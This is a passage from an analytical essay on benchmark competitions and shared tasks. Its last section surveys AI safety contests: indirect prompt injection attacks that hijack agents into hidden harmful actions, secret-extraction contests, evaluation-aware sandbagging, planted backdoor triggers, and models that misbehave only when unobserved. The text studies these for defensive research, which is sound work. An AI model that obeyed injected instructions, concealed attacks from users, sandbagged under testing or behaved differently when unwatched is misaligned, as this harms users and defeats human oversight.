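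| Prizewinner | Hidden clips made by Meta | Clips from the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 0.198 | 0.661 |
| WM | 0.179 | 0.681 |
| NTechLab | 0.170 | 0.704 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 0.188 | 0.683 |
| The Medics | 0.216 | 0.662 |

The winners did well on new clips of the same kind as the public ones, which suggests that they had not mainly overfitted to the public clips. On clips from the internet, they did hardly better than a constant guess. Log loss makes this result look somewhat worse than it was, because the detectors were often too confident. The best AUC on the internet clips was about 73%, against 50% for guessing.

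Of these five entries, the one that did best on Meta's clips did worst on the internet clips, partly because of how the five were selected. Their overall scores were nearly equal, so an entry that was better on one half had to be worse on the other. Across all submissions, Dolhansky and colleagues found that models that did well on Meta's clips also tended to do well on the internet clips.

The order of the winners means little, since their overall scores ranged only from 0.428 to 0.437. *Assessment Framework for Deepfake Detection in Real-world Situations* (2023) argues that removing a few fakes or blurring the videos slightly more could have changed the order.

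The ranking also depended on which training data Meta allowed. The top two teams in the preliminary standings lost their places because of outside data. One of them, All Faces Are Real, had collected faces from YouTube videos whose licence allowed commercial use. The published rules required outside data to be free to all entrants and announced on the forum. Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner* (2020) reports that the team said it had met those conditions, but that Meta then asked for permission from the individuals in the videos, which the team had no way to get. Meta had reason to care about consent, since it had paid its own actors for their consent. But varied faces from the internet may be what a detector needs for internet videos, so the official result probably understates what entrants could do at the time.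 The disqualifications don't change the general picture, because no entrant reached 70% on the hidden clips.

### From ImageNet to practical tasks

The rebuilt ImageNet test has the same limitation as Meta's own clips. It shows only that progress carried over to new pictures from the same source, which would have much the same background cues. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that conclusions about other image problems need further assumptions and separate evidence.

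The evidence that progress on ImageNet carries over to other data is mixed. Recht and colleagues cite a study by Simon Kornblith and others, which found that better ImageNet models usually did better on other image collections too, after retraining. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) tested models with ImageNet accuracy from 57% to 83% on six collections gathered for practical purposes, such as identifying animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. On several of the six, models with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently do better. For some tasks, altering the training pictures to add variety helped when a better network design did not.

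A team that chose its network by ImageNet score could therefore have misdirected its effort, even though the ImageNet ranking was sound.

### When the training data contain the test

The reassuring results of 2019 rest on the assumption that models had not trained on the test data. That was reasonable for ImageNet, where researchers trained on a fixed set of other pictures. But developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include published tests and their answers. This problem, called contamination, can distort scores more than adaptive overfitting does, because a contaminated model may have memorised the answers, while a developer who watches a leaderboard sees only scores.

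Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), a group of current and former Kaggle staff, argue in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that competitions are the best standard of rigour available. They write that the findings on Kaggle and ImageNet had deeply surprised them, and that overfitting was not the main problem. But every major language model they had tested showed detailed knowledge of the contents of Kaggle's standard test datasets. They don't estimate how much this raises scores, so their observation shows that the risk is real but not how large it is.

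One proposal is to treat a test as leaked once anyone puts it online or sends it to a model over the internet. Under that rule, no published test can stay trustworthy, and researchers must give up some ability to repeat one another's experiments exactly. Competitions fit the rule well because all the teams face a new task at the same time. Some competitions score entries against answers that don't exist when the teams submit them. In CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions before laboratories had determined them. The organisers of the Konwinski Prize, for programs that fix software problems, freeze the entries for three months and then test them on problems reported in the meantime.

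This argument is strong on contamination but weaker as a case for making competitions the general standard. Sculley and colleagues' own examples show how easily competitions leak answers in other ways. In a contest to detect extraterrestrial signals, the organisers had processed the files class by class and left the time stamps in place, so entrants could tell a file's class from its time stamp. Sculley and colleagues reply that thousands of competitors soon expose such faults, but a team that finds a leak has a reason to keep quiet about it. A research paper had described the test data for an earthquake prediction contest before it began, and a few teams found the paper and used it to their advantage.

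They also consider the objection that a deadline shuts out good ideas that arrive late. They answer that combining the entries to a finished competition has improved little or not at all on the best entries, so the entrants must already have got nearly everything they could out of the data. But combining existing entries can't show what a new kind of method would do, such as the pre-trained speech models that ASVspoof barred in 2021.

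Closed models also make it harder to keep test data hidden. Kaggle can guarantee that nobody sees the data by running entries on its own machines without a network connection. This works for models that anyone can download, but the companies behind the leading closed models would have to hand them over. Otherwise, the test questions have to be sent to the companies' servers, which counts as a leak under Sculley and colleagues' rule.

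New data also can't correct a badly chosen task, such as the one that hid the value of links in TREC's early web searches.

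## How successive rounds concentrate a field, and how slowly gaps are repaired

A new round of a shared task brings new data, but teams arrive with methods, training sets and habits from earlier rounds. Between 2015 and 2020, machine learning researchers increasingly concentrated on a few datasets, and from 2013 one family of methods pulled far ahead of the rest. Experiments suggest that people search less widely once they have seen a fairly good solution. In four cases from TREC and ASVspoof, organisers took two to ten years to close a gap in their tests. But some recurring competitions have helped define a neglected problem or kept researchers working on a hard one for decades.

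### How one round shapes the next

A method that does well in one round often becomes a baseline in the next, the system that newcomers start from and have to beat. AASIST and RawNet2, which had done well on earlier ASVspoof data, were the baselines in 2024. Old data can also carry over. In 2024 the team from Vicomtech and Granada added recordings from the 2019 round to its training data, so the attacks that organisers chose in 2019 were still influencing what detectors learned.

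Publishing strengthens the pattern. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, machine learning researchers justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the best existing score. Suppose years of tuning have cut the standard detector's error rate to 3%, and a new kind of detector starts at 5% but could reach 1% with as much work. The first paper about the new detector has to report 5%, which looks like a failure, so the work needed to reach 1% may never happen.

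In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) describe the safest career choice as getting a record score with the least investment, which in practice means making a small change to the current best method. They interviewed researchers, officials and technology executives. A principal scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power guarantees some improvement, whereas an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable.

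They also point out that papers used to include learning curves, which plot a method's accuracy against the number of training examples, but now mostly report only tables of accuracy. This makes it harder to see when a method learns well from few examples.

Students may then learn the shared task as if it were the whole field. Wajdi Zaghouani, who has spent twenty years building resources for Arabic language processing, describes this in his own group in *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026). He writes that the group entered many shared tasks between 2023 and 2025, partly to train students, and produced many papers of uneven depth. A student who adapts one language model to eight tasks in a year learns practical engineering but never gets to know a single problem well. The group submitted entries on the readability of Arabic texts and on propaganda in memes, and he thinks both subjects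 deserved far more time than a submission deadline allowed.

### Measuring the concentration

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues measured how unevenly researchers use datasets. They sorted 26,691 papers from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning research, into 133 tasks such as face recognition. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if researchers use all datasets equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. The coefficient is the average difference in use between two datasets, divided by twice the average use.

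Suppose researchers use one dataset 68 times and four others 8 times each. Four of the ten possible pairs differ by 60 uses and the other six don't differ, so the average difference is 24. Dividing this by twice the average use of 20 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.60.

That was the median across tasks in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. In the example, a rise of that size would increase the leading dataset's share from about 59 uses in 100 to 68. The trend was weaker in language processing, where its direction depended on the statistical model.

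Most research communities had created more datasets for their own task than they had borrowed from others, but they used the borrowed ones more, so a shortage of new datasets does not explain the trend. Only 7.49% of papers on generating images tested their systems on data made for that purpose. Across the whole catalogue, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for over half of all uses.

Koch and colleagues do not treat all of this as harmful. Researchers need to work on a benchmark together for a while to find out whether it is any good, and only a few institutions can collect some kinds of data, such as medical records. The study covers datasets in general, most of which do not belong to a recurring competition.

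*Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) estimated each institution's influence from the citation counts of the benchmarks it helped to write and the "stars" that programmers gave their software pages. Influence was highly concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.89, though the figure is rough, partly because a language model supplied the benchmark authors' affiliations. In a simulation, concentration fell when new benchmarks appeared more often, while stronger penalties for overfitting had little effect. But new benchmarks may not be enough, since Koch and colleagues found that researchers kept using old datasets even when they had plenty of new ones.

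Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, looked instead at the benchmarks that 11 AI developers highlighted when they released 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they counted, 63.2% were each highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. The two studies are compatible, because researchers can cite the same few benchmarks while companies advertise whichever scores suit them. Concentration is therefore not inevitable, but the alternative here is hardly better, because nobody can compare the models when every developer picks its own tests, and making comparison possible is one of the main reasons for having a shared task.

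### One family of methods

Koch and Peterson make the broader claim that benchmarking helped turn AI research into a "monoculture" of ever-larger neural networks. They estimated how many papers appeared on each family of machine learning methods from 1993 to 2018. Work on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, rose sharply in 2013, while work on the other families stayed roughly level. Because the field was growing so fast, their share of it fell steeply.

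The turning point came at the 2012 ImageNet competition, where a neural network called AlexNet had an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than any competitor's. Its design was close to that of LeNet, a network from 1989, but training on graphics chips made it possible to use 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000.

*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which covers the same history, adds a reason why the pattern sustained itself. Its abstract argues that benchmarks reward accuracy, at which large networks excel, and that because these networks are so hard to interpret, other ways of judging research became more difficult and researchers had to rely on benchmarks even more.

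The publication counts can't show how much of the shift was due to benchmarking. Researchers would presumably have moved to a much better method anyway, and Koch and Peterson also credit faster chips, larger datasets and technology companies' money. Neural networks had been out of favour in the early 2000s, and the ImageNet competition gave them a chance to win in public. It may have narrowed the field afterwards, but it first corrected the neglect of a method that worked well. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt calls the deep learning revolution a triumph for benchmarks, which he says worked even though they "shouldn't have".

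Entrants who use the same kind of model can still use it in different ways. *Beyond Free-Form Generation* (Xiao, 2026) studied public descriptions of 517 entries to Kaggle competitions. In one competition, on matching students' wrong answers to the misconceptions behind them, 21 entries used language models of the same broad type but between them had five different combinations of outputs, such as free text, scores and rankings. This is modest evidence of variety, because all 21 depended on one kind of model.

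### Experiments on early disclosure and partial data

Historical data leave it unclear whether seeing a good solution makes people search less widely. *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) tested this with a two-week computational biology contest on TopCoder, a site for programming competitions. The contest had 733 subjects, according to Boudreau and Lakhani's 2013 working paper. The researchers matched them on skill and randomly assigned them to one of three disclosure rules, according to notes on a 2014 talk by Lakhani.

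Under intermediate disclosure, entrants could see and reuse one another's solutions during the contest, while under final disclosure they had to wait until it ended. According to a summary by Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues such experiments, final disclosure attracted more entrants, more effort and a greater variety of approaches, but much of the effort went into approaches that were not very good. With intermediate disclosure, entrants tried fewer approaches, and their scores rose smoothly until many were close to the maximum.

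Openness therefore narrowed the search, but it also helped people improve on what already worked. Innovation Growth Lab's policy summary concludes that intermediate disclosure is probably more useful when an effective solution is already known, and final disclosure when there is none.

Most shared tasks combine the two disclosure rules. Teams usually keep their methods private during a round and explain them afterwards. Each round therefore resembles a contest with final disclosure, while a series of rounds resembles one long contest with intermediate disclosure. If the comparison holds, a series should be good at refining a known approach and worse at finding an unfamiliar one. A two-week contest on a single problem can't show whether a field that narrows its search this way misses a better approach over ten years.

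Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, studied a case where information does harm. The name comes from a joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Suppose there are five closed boxes. One pays $10 to everyone who opens it, one pays $6 and three pay $1. Five people each open one box, tell the others what they found, and then choose again.

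If people know nothing about the boxes and each opens a different one, they earn $3.80 each on average in the first turn. One of them finds the $10, so everyone earns $10 in the second turn, for an average total of $13.80. If they know from the start which box pays $6, each can earn $12 by taking it twice. The other four boxes pay only $3.25 on average, so a person who tries one of them and then takes the better of the two known boxes can expect $10.25. Each person therefore sensibly takes the $6 twice, and nobody finds the $10.

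In Hoelzemann and colleagues' online experiment, revealing the true value of one project could lower individual earnings by 17% and the chance of finding the best project by 54%, compared with showing people no data. They also report suggestive evidence from genetics that data on moderately promising genes delayed valuable discoveries by an average of 1.6 years.

The harm arises when the known option is attractive but not the best. A baseline with published scores is often such an option, because teams know how well it performs but not how well an untried method would. But real researchers, unlike the people in the experiment, don't all want the same thing. Some will try an unlikely idea because it interests them or because a discovery would make their name.

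### The track that nobody entered

Entrants also narrow a field by deciding where to compete. King reports that in the 2024 competition on detecting fake singing, dozens of teams entered the track with clean recordings and none entered the one with recordings from upload websites. The organisers had included the realistic problem, so their choice of tasks did not cause the gap.

The entry figures don't show why teams preferred the clean track. It was closer to the speech data that many of them presumably knew, and a team with a few weeks to spare may prefer a problem on which it can expect a respectable score. Each team that chose the clean track also made the other less attractive, since a ranking without competitors is worth little. Organisers could avoid this by putting both kinds of recording in one test set with one official score, as Meta did in its deepfake competition.

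### How long the gaps lasted

The table shows when each gap first affected a round and when the organisers changed the task or the data to address it. These dates give a rough idea of how quickly organisers repair a known gap.

| Gap | First round affected | Public warning | Change to the test | Years from first round | Years from warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of links in web search | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2 | 1 |
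| Silence in ASVspoof data | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 | 5 | 3 |
| Adversarial attacks in ASVspoof | 2015 | 2020 | 2024 | 9 | 4 |
| Web spam in TREC | 1999 | 2000 | 2009 | 10 | 9 |

The warning dates are approximate, because someone may have made the same point earlier in a less visible place. The sample is also biased towards quick repairs, because it includes only gaps that organisers eventually addressed.

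Outsiders raised the first two problems. Search company executives told TREC's organisers that their task was unlike most web searches, and Müller and colleagues showed how much detectors relied on silence. People close to the organisers, or organisers themselves, warned of the other two. Andrei Broder of AltaVista spoke about adversarial search at TREC, and Tomi Kinnunen, an ASVspoof organiser, co-wrote the 2020 survey *The Attacker's Perspective on Automatic Speaker Verification*, which dealt with adversarial attacks.

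Ignorance therefore explains little of the delay after a warning, and the amount of work the repair takes explains more. TREC's organisers could test the value of links for finding home pages with new queries and answers for the pages they already had. To include a realistic amount of spam, they needed a new collection, the far larger ClueWeb09. They had also argued that a fixed collection could not be used to study spam properly, which gave them a reason not to try.

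The interval between rounds also affects how quickly gaps are repaired. TREC runs every year, but ASVspoof held no round between 2021 and 2024. Its organisers measured the silence clue in one round and removed it from the test data in the next, so three years was about as fast as their schedule allowed. They let one round pass after the survey before addressing adversarial attacks.

Some repairs were partial. The 2024 training data still contained the silence clue, and the adversarial filters in the test set can't adapt to new detectors. Finding a flaw also didn't prevent a similar one later. Chettri and Sturm had found telltale silences in the 2017 data, but fakes and genuine recordings differed in their silences again in the 2019 data.

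### Why researchers keep using flawed data

Researchers can keep using a flawed dataset even after a corrected one is released. The KDD Cup data on computer intrusions, for example, stayed in use long after researchers had described its faults.

One reason is that corrected data can make a new method look worse. Chettri and colleagues' detector, for instance, had a higher error rate once they trimmed the telltale beginnings and endings from the recordings. A researcher who reports the higher figure seems to have a poorer detector than a rival who used the flawed recordings. Reporting both figures would solve the problem, but it takes extra work, and older papers give only the figure for the flawed recordings.

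There are also good reasons to keep old data available. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) gives the example of a well-known table of Boston house prices. It remains public so that researchers can trace and repeat earlier results and study its social bias, although other uses are discouraged. But keeping a dataset public for these purposes also lets people use it in new papers.

Even withdrawing a dataset may not end its use. Two of the eight leading face recognition datasets in Koch and colleagues' study, MegaFace and MS-Celeb-1M, had been retracted by the time they wrote. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) describes another dataset, which its makers took down in June 2019 after press reports about privacy. Copies and modified versions remained free to download, and researchers kept publishing papers that used them. The makers had withdrawn the data for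 ethical reasons, which one might expect to carry more weight than a technical flaw. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) notes that retiring datasets has received far less attention than creating and using them.

### Shared tasks that helped to define a problem

Zaghouani's experience is also some of the best evidence for shared tasks. In the mid-2000s, Arabic had hundreds of millions of speakers but very little public data for language research. He and his colleagues built a large collection of Arabic texts with their errors corrected, and he credits its influence mainly to the shared tasks they organised around it in 2014 and 2015, which brought in teams that would otherwise have had no reason to work on the problem. With later collections too, he found that data alone attracted limited interest, while a competition led to collaborations that sometimes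 continued for years on other subjects.

A shared task can also force researchers to define their problem. CheckThat!, a series on fact-checking, included the task of deciding which claims are worth checking. The people labelling the data disagreed, and it turned out that they understood "worth checking" differently. A claim might deserve checking because it is important, can be verified or is likely to be believed by a particular audience. Teams had to discuss this before they could compare systems, and several papers from the series were more about redefining the task than about performance. Zaghouani therefore recommends holding a shared task before a definition has settled.

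The same research community also had a blind spot about dialects. It began with Modern Standard Arabic, the language of news and official documents, and assumed that its tools would need only some adaptation for the dialects people use in conversation. The tools transferred much less well than expected, and the community took about a decade to abandon the assumption. Zaghouani doesn't blame shared tasks for this, and the early choice of data seems a likelier cause. He is an organiser giving a personal account, and there is no similar language without shared tasks to compare with Arabic.

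Marivate (2026), in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, reports a similar mix of benefits and harms for other languages with little data. Shared tasks and community projects greatly increased the number of languages that researchers worked on. But leaderboards also encouraged teams to pursue scores at the expense of understanding, and standard formats obscured grammatical differences between language families. Fewer than 80 of Africa's more than 2,100 languages are still included in any language-processing benchmark.

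### CASP and protein structures

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction, is perhaps the strongest case for running the same competition for decades. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which can take months or years to determine in a laboratory. Every two years since 1994, CASP's organisers have asked teams to predict the shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences alone. They choose proteins whose structures laboratories have just determined or soon will, but have not yet published, so entrants can't tune their systems to the answers or find them in their training data.

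The main score measures how closely a prediction matches the laboratory structure. The organisers lay one over the other and calculate the share of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true position (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The score is the average of the four shares, so 70%, 85%, 95% and 100% give 87.5. In the fourteenth round, in 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of about 92, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods for many proteins. Its leaders, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

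*AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) argues that CASP's critical contribution was a clear problem and a consistent test, which mobilised a whole research community. That is plausible, but AlphaFold 2 also depended on DeepMind's money and computers, and on a public archive of structures that laboratories had spent decades determining. CASP let researchers recognise the breakthrough at once, but it is harder to say how much sooner CASP made it happen.

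For most of CASP's history, the main task was to predict one fixed shape for each protein, but many proteins change shape as they work or bind to other molecules, and some have no stable shape at all. A method can also score highly without showing how a chain folds or whether a small mutation will stop the protein from working. CASP can only score predictions for proteins whose structures a laboratory has determined, so proteins that are hard to study are likely to be underrepresented.

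Once the main task was largely solved in 2020, the organisers used the next round, in 2022, to drop some older categories and add RNA, small molecules bound to proteins, and proteins with several shapes. According to their summary of that round, older methods still did better than deep learning on RNA and small molecules, so the success of 2020 had not carried over to these problems. For single proteins, all the most successful entries were built around AlphaFold 2.

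## What AI safety competitions and red-teaming challenges have tested so far

AI safety competitions are much younger than TREC or CASP. In most of them, entrants either try to make a model misbehave or look for a flaw the organisers planted in one. A few offer prizes for new safety tests. The organisers usually decide in advance what counts as a failure, so the results are informative about known kinds of failure, but an entrant who finds a different kind often gets no credit.

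### Contests to hijack AI agents

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail so that its makers can find the weakness. Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run public red-teaming contests since September 2024. Most of its recent contests concern indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an e-mail, web page or file that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from Reflection AI, lists six such rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. At that pace, Gray Swan can update scenarios and models far more often than the organisers of ASVspoof could.

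Gray Swan's largest contest so far began in October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded its $300,000 in prizes, and that new scenarios appeared each week until November 2. Entrants attacked production agents, which are models combined with the software that companies run around them.

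Detailed results are available for an earlier round, which lasted three weeks and covered 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes its 41 scenarios. Each began with an agent partway through an ordinary job, such as sorting e-mail or fixing code. In each one, the organisers specified one harmful action, such as marking an e-mail about a contract deadline as read. The entrant wrote the text for one place that an outsider could plausibly control, and the agent then had a single turn to act.

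In most scenarios an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the specified action, and a language model graded the agent's reply to the user from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, which always included giving no sign of the attack. An entrant who made the agent take a different harmful action, or who succeeded in a way the user would notice, generally earned nothing.

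Every model failed some of the time, with the share of attacks that succeeded ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). But entrants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, so the odds depend heavily on the scenario.

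These are not real-world attack rates. Entrants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action would count, advantages few real attackers would have, but they could not adjust an attack over several turns. The organisers also switched off extended reasoning in most of the models for a fair comparison with models that lacked it, so the results are a poorer guide to agents that use it.

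Gray Swan ran a larger and broader contest with the UK government's AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), entrants had to make agents leak confidential information, adopt forbidden goals, give out prohibited information or take forbidden actions. They could chat with the agent directly or use indirect injection, which succeeded nearly five times as often. Automated systems judged the attacks first, and government experts heard appeals.

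| | Agent challenge, 2025 | Indirect injection round, published 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One month | Three weeks |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Entrants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Success rate, most robust model | 1.47% | 0.5% |
| Success rate, least robust model | 6.49% | 8.5% |

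The table can't show whether agents became safer, because the scenarios, models and rules all changed. The drop in entrants is also hard to interpret. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots did, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. But the later contest was also shorter and offered less than a quarter of the money.

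### Thousands of successes, fewer weaknesses

A large number of successful attacks may come from a small number of weaknesses. According to Gray Swan (2025), the top five entrants in 2025 all finished with 924 "unique breaks", and speed decided their order. Since 924 is 44 scenarios times 21 models, they had presumably broken every or nearly every combination that counted. Finding another way to break the same combinations, or a kind of failure the scenarios didn't cover, would not have raised their scores.

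In the later round, Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates from the data. They then found 63 successful attacks with almost the same wording, all from one person, that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. This result was important because it points to a weakness that many models share, but the total of 8,648 counts that one weakness 63 times. TREC's pools had a similar limitation, since more entries helped only if they differed from the ones already there.

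Repetition among attacks matters most when developers train models on them. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which training on more prompt injections left agents easier to hijack. Developers therefore can't assume that training on more contest data will make their models safer.

### Public events and an open-ended brief

The first large public red-teaming event for language models took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. About 2,200 people tested eight models in sessions of up to 50 minutes, on topics the organisers had prepared.

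*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes later events that recruited from a wider public. A 2024 pilot for NIST was open to all US residents, and participants tried to get as many rule-breaking outputs as possible from three models. A challenge run by Singapore's media and technology regulator tested for cultural bias across nine countries and languages. The results of such a contest depend on who takes part, since a judge who doesn't know a culture may not recognise a stereotype about it.

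OpenAI gave entrants more freedom in August 2025. Its Kaggle challenge offered a $500,000 prize pool for "novel" vulnerabilities (Weedon, 2025, *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*). The target was gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone could download. Entrants could submit up to five findings with reproducible experiments, and a panel judged them. *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a notice from MCML, a German research centre whose team did well, reports more than 5,900 participants but just over 600 places in the ranking, so many who signed up probably never submitted anything.

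The jury gave ndurner's work on "evaluation-aware sandbagging" an honourable mention, according to ndurner's *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, and the worry is that a model might do this when it detects a test. This finding would have been hard to fit into the four categories of the agent challenge held that spring.

Because the brief was open, the judges had to compare very different findings, and the organisers gave them about two weeks to do it. Their ranking can't show how often the model fails or whether it is safer than another. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the challenge opened on the day OpenAI released the model. OpenAI could use the findings in later models but could not repair the copies people had already downloaded.

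Gray Swan tried a much smaller version at DEF CON in 2025. It offered four $250 prizes for attacks that impressed a panel, instead of counting successful attacks.

### Keeping a defended model useful

A ranking based only on attack success would favour a model that refused every request. According to Gray Swan, the 2025 agent challenge partly corrected for this by setting aside $10,000 for entrants who found harmless requests that the agents refused. The main ranking of models was still based only on the attacks.

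In a 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, teams first built defences to stop a language model from revealing a secret. The organisers tested whether the model remained useful with each defence, much as DARPA required repaired programs to keep working. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) reports that they accepted 44 of the 72 defences on this basis. Teams then attacked the accepted defences in 137,063 chats and broke every one at least once.

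The SaTML result is evidence against calling any of these defences secure, but it doesn't show that they were useless. A defence that fails once in thousands of chats may still stop most casual attackers. The defenders also had to finalise their defences before they saw the attacks. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a similar setup, in which attackers tried to extract a user's data from a simulated e-mail assistant defended by the organisers.

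### Finding hidden triggers

Some flaws in AI models are deliberate. A hidden trigger, also called a trojan or backdoor, is an input pattern that makes an otherwise normal model misbehave. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop ways to detect these triggers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme's methods and results.

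In the threat model, an organisation receives a finished model from a supplier and can't inspect the training data or process. Entrants submitted programs that examined a model and estimated the probability that it contained a trigger. NIST ran these programs, without a network connection, on hidden test models. Contracted research teams did most of the work, although outsiders could also enter. Over the programme, the organisers built 27 datasets with 19,264 models, about half of them with triggers. The models' tasks included recognising images, answering questions and detecting malware.

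At first, the main score was cross-entropy, the same measure as the log loss in Meta's deepfake competition. A detector that gives a clean model a 0.9 probability of having a trigger gets a penalty of −ln(0.1), or 2.3. At a probability of 0.99, the penalty is 4.6, although the model is misclassified in both cases. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme values. The organisers eventually switched to AUC, which depends only on whether triggered models get higher probabilities than clean ones. Teams could then concentrate on detection, but calibration no longer earned credit, as in ASVspoof.

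The organisers also checked for overfitting with a second hidden set. In one image recognition round, detectors did better on the training models than on either hidden set, but not significantly better on the hidden set used for repeated testing than on the second one, which agrees with the findings on Kaggle. Performance dropped more when detectors were tested on models from a different round. Detectors that did well in one of three image recognition rounds often did badly on models from the other two, although some teams' later detectors generalised better.

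A model with a trigger qualified for the test only if the trigger worked reliably, which in one language model round meant more than 95% of the time. This rule left out a possible threat, because an attacker who can try repeatedly could manage with a weaker trigger. Researchers later ran the detectors on models with weaker triggers. In a question-answering round, the median fall in AUC was less than 0.05. In the language model round, four detectors that had been perfect on the official test had widely varying results on the weaker triggers, and the worst did roughly no better than guessing. Both sets in that round had only 12 models, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

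Detectors also flagged clean models that had learned shortcuts, and the scoring counted these flags as errors. But Reese and colleagues note that an attacker might exploit such a shortcut just like a planted trigger, so a detector could lose points for finding a real vulnerability.

Late in the programme, the organisers added rounds in which entrants had to remove triggers without harming the model. They scored each triggered model by

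fidelity = (S₀ − S₁)/S₀ × A₁/A₀,

where S₀ and S₁ are the trigger's success rates before and after the repair, and A₀ and A₁ are the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks. If the trigger's success falls from 100% to 20% and accuracy falls from 60% to 54%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. For clean models only the accuracy ratio counted, so a method that changed nothing scored 1 on each clean model and 0 on each triggered one.

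The published averages for the language model round imply that nine of its 21 test models were clean, so an entry that did nothing would have scored about 0.43. The best published score was 0.52, and Reese and colleagues therefore describe complete removal as unsolved.

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, hosted Trojan Detection Challenges in 2022 and 2023. In 2022, entrants in one track had to plant triggers that were hard to detect, so entrants as well as the organisers designed attacks. The 2023 challenge moved to language models and added a red-teaming track with a fixed list of harmful behaviours.

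### Prizes for new safety tests

The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, paid for new benchmarks rather than attacks or detectors. Its SafeBench competition awarded $250,000 to eight of nearly 100 submissions in 2025, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. Entrants could propose benchmarks for robustness, monitoring, alignment or safety applications. The judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy its measurements were to evaluate.

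The three first prizes, of $50,000 each, went to work on fairly familiar problems. AgentDojo, which Invariant Labs developed with ETH Zurich, tests AI agents under attack. Cybench, described in Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*, measures models' cybersecurity skills, and BackdoorLLM covers triggers planted in language models. The preference for easy measurement may have favoured such problems.

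However, one of the smaller prizes went to Poser, a set of model pairs in which one model in each pair misbehaves only when it is unlikely to be caught. So entrants could win with a less familiar problem if they found a way to measure it. It is less clear how much new work the prizes caused. AgentDojo, for example, was released and presented at NeurIPS before it won.

### How the formats compare

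| Competition | Who chose the failures | Could attackers adapt? | Could defenders respond? | Could another kind of failure win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI | Organisers | Between rounds | Yes, by resubmitting | No |
| SaTML 2024 | Organisers | Yes | Only before the attacks | No |
| Agent challenge, 2025 | Organisers | Yes | After the contest | No |
| Indirect injection rounds | Organisers | Yes | Between rounds | No |
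| gpt-oss challenge | Entrants | Yes | Only in later models | Yes |
| SafeBench | Entrants, within four areas | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes, if measurable |

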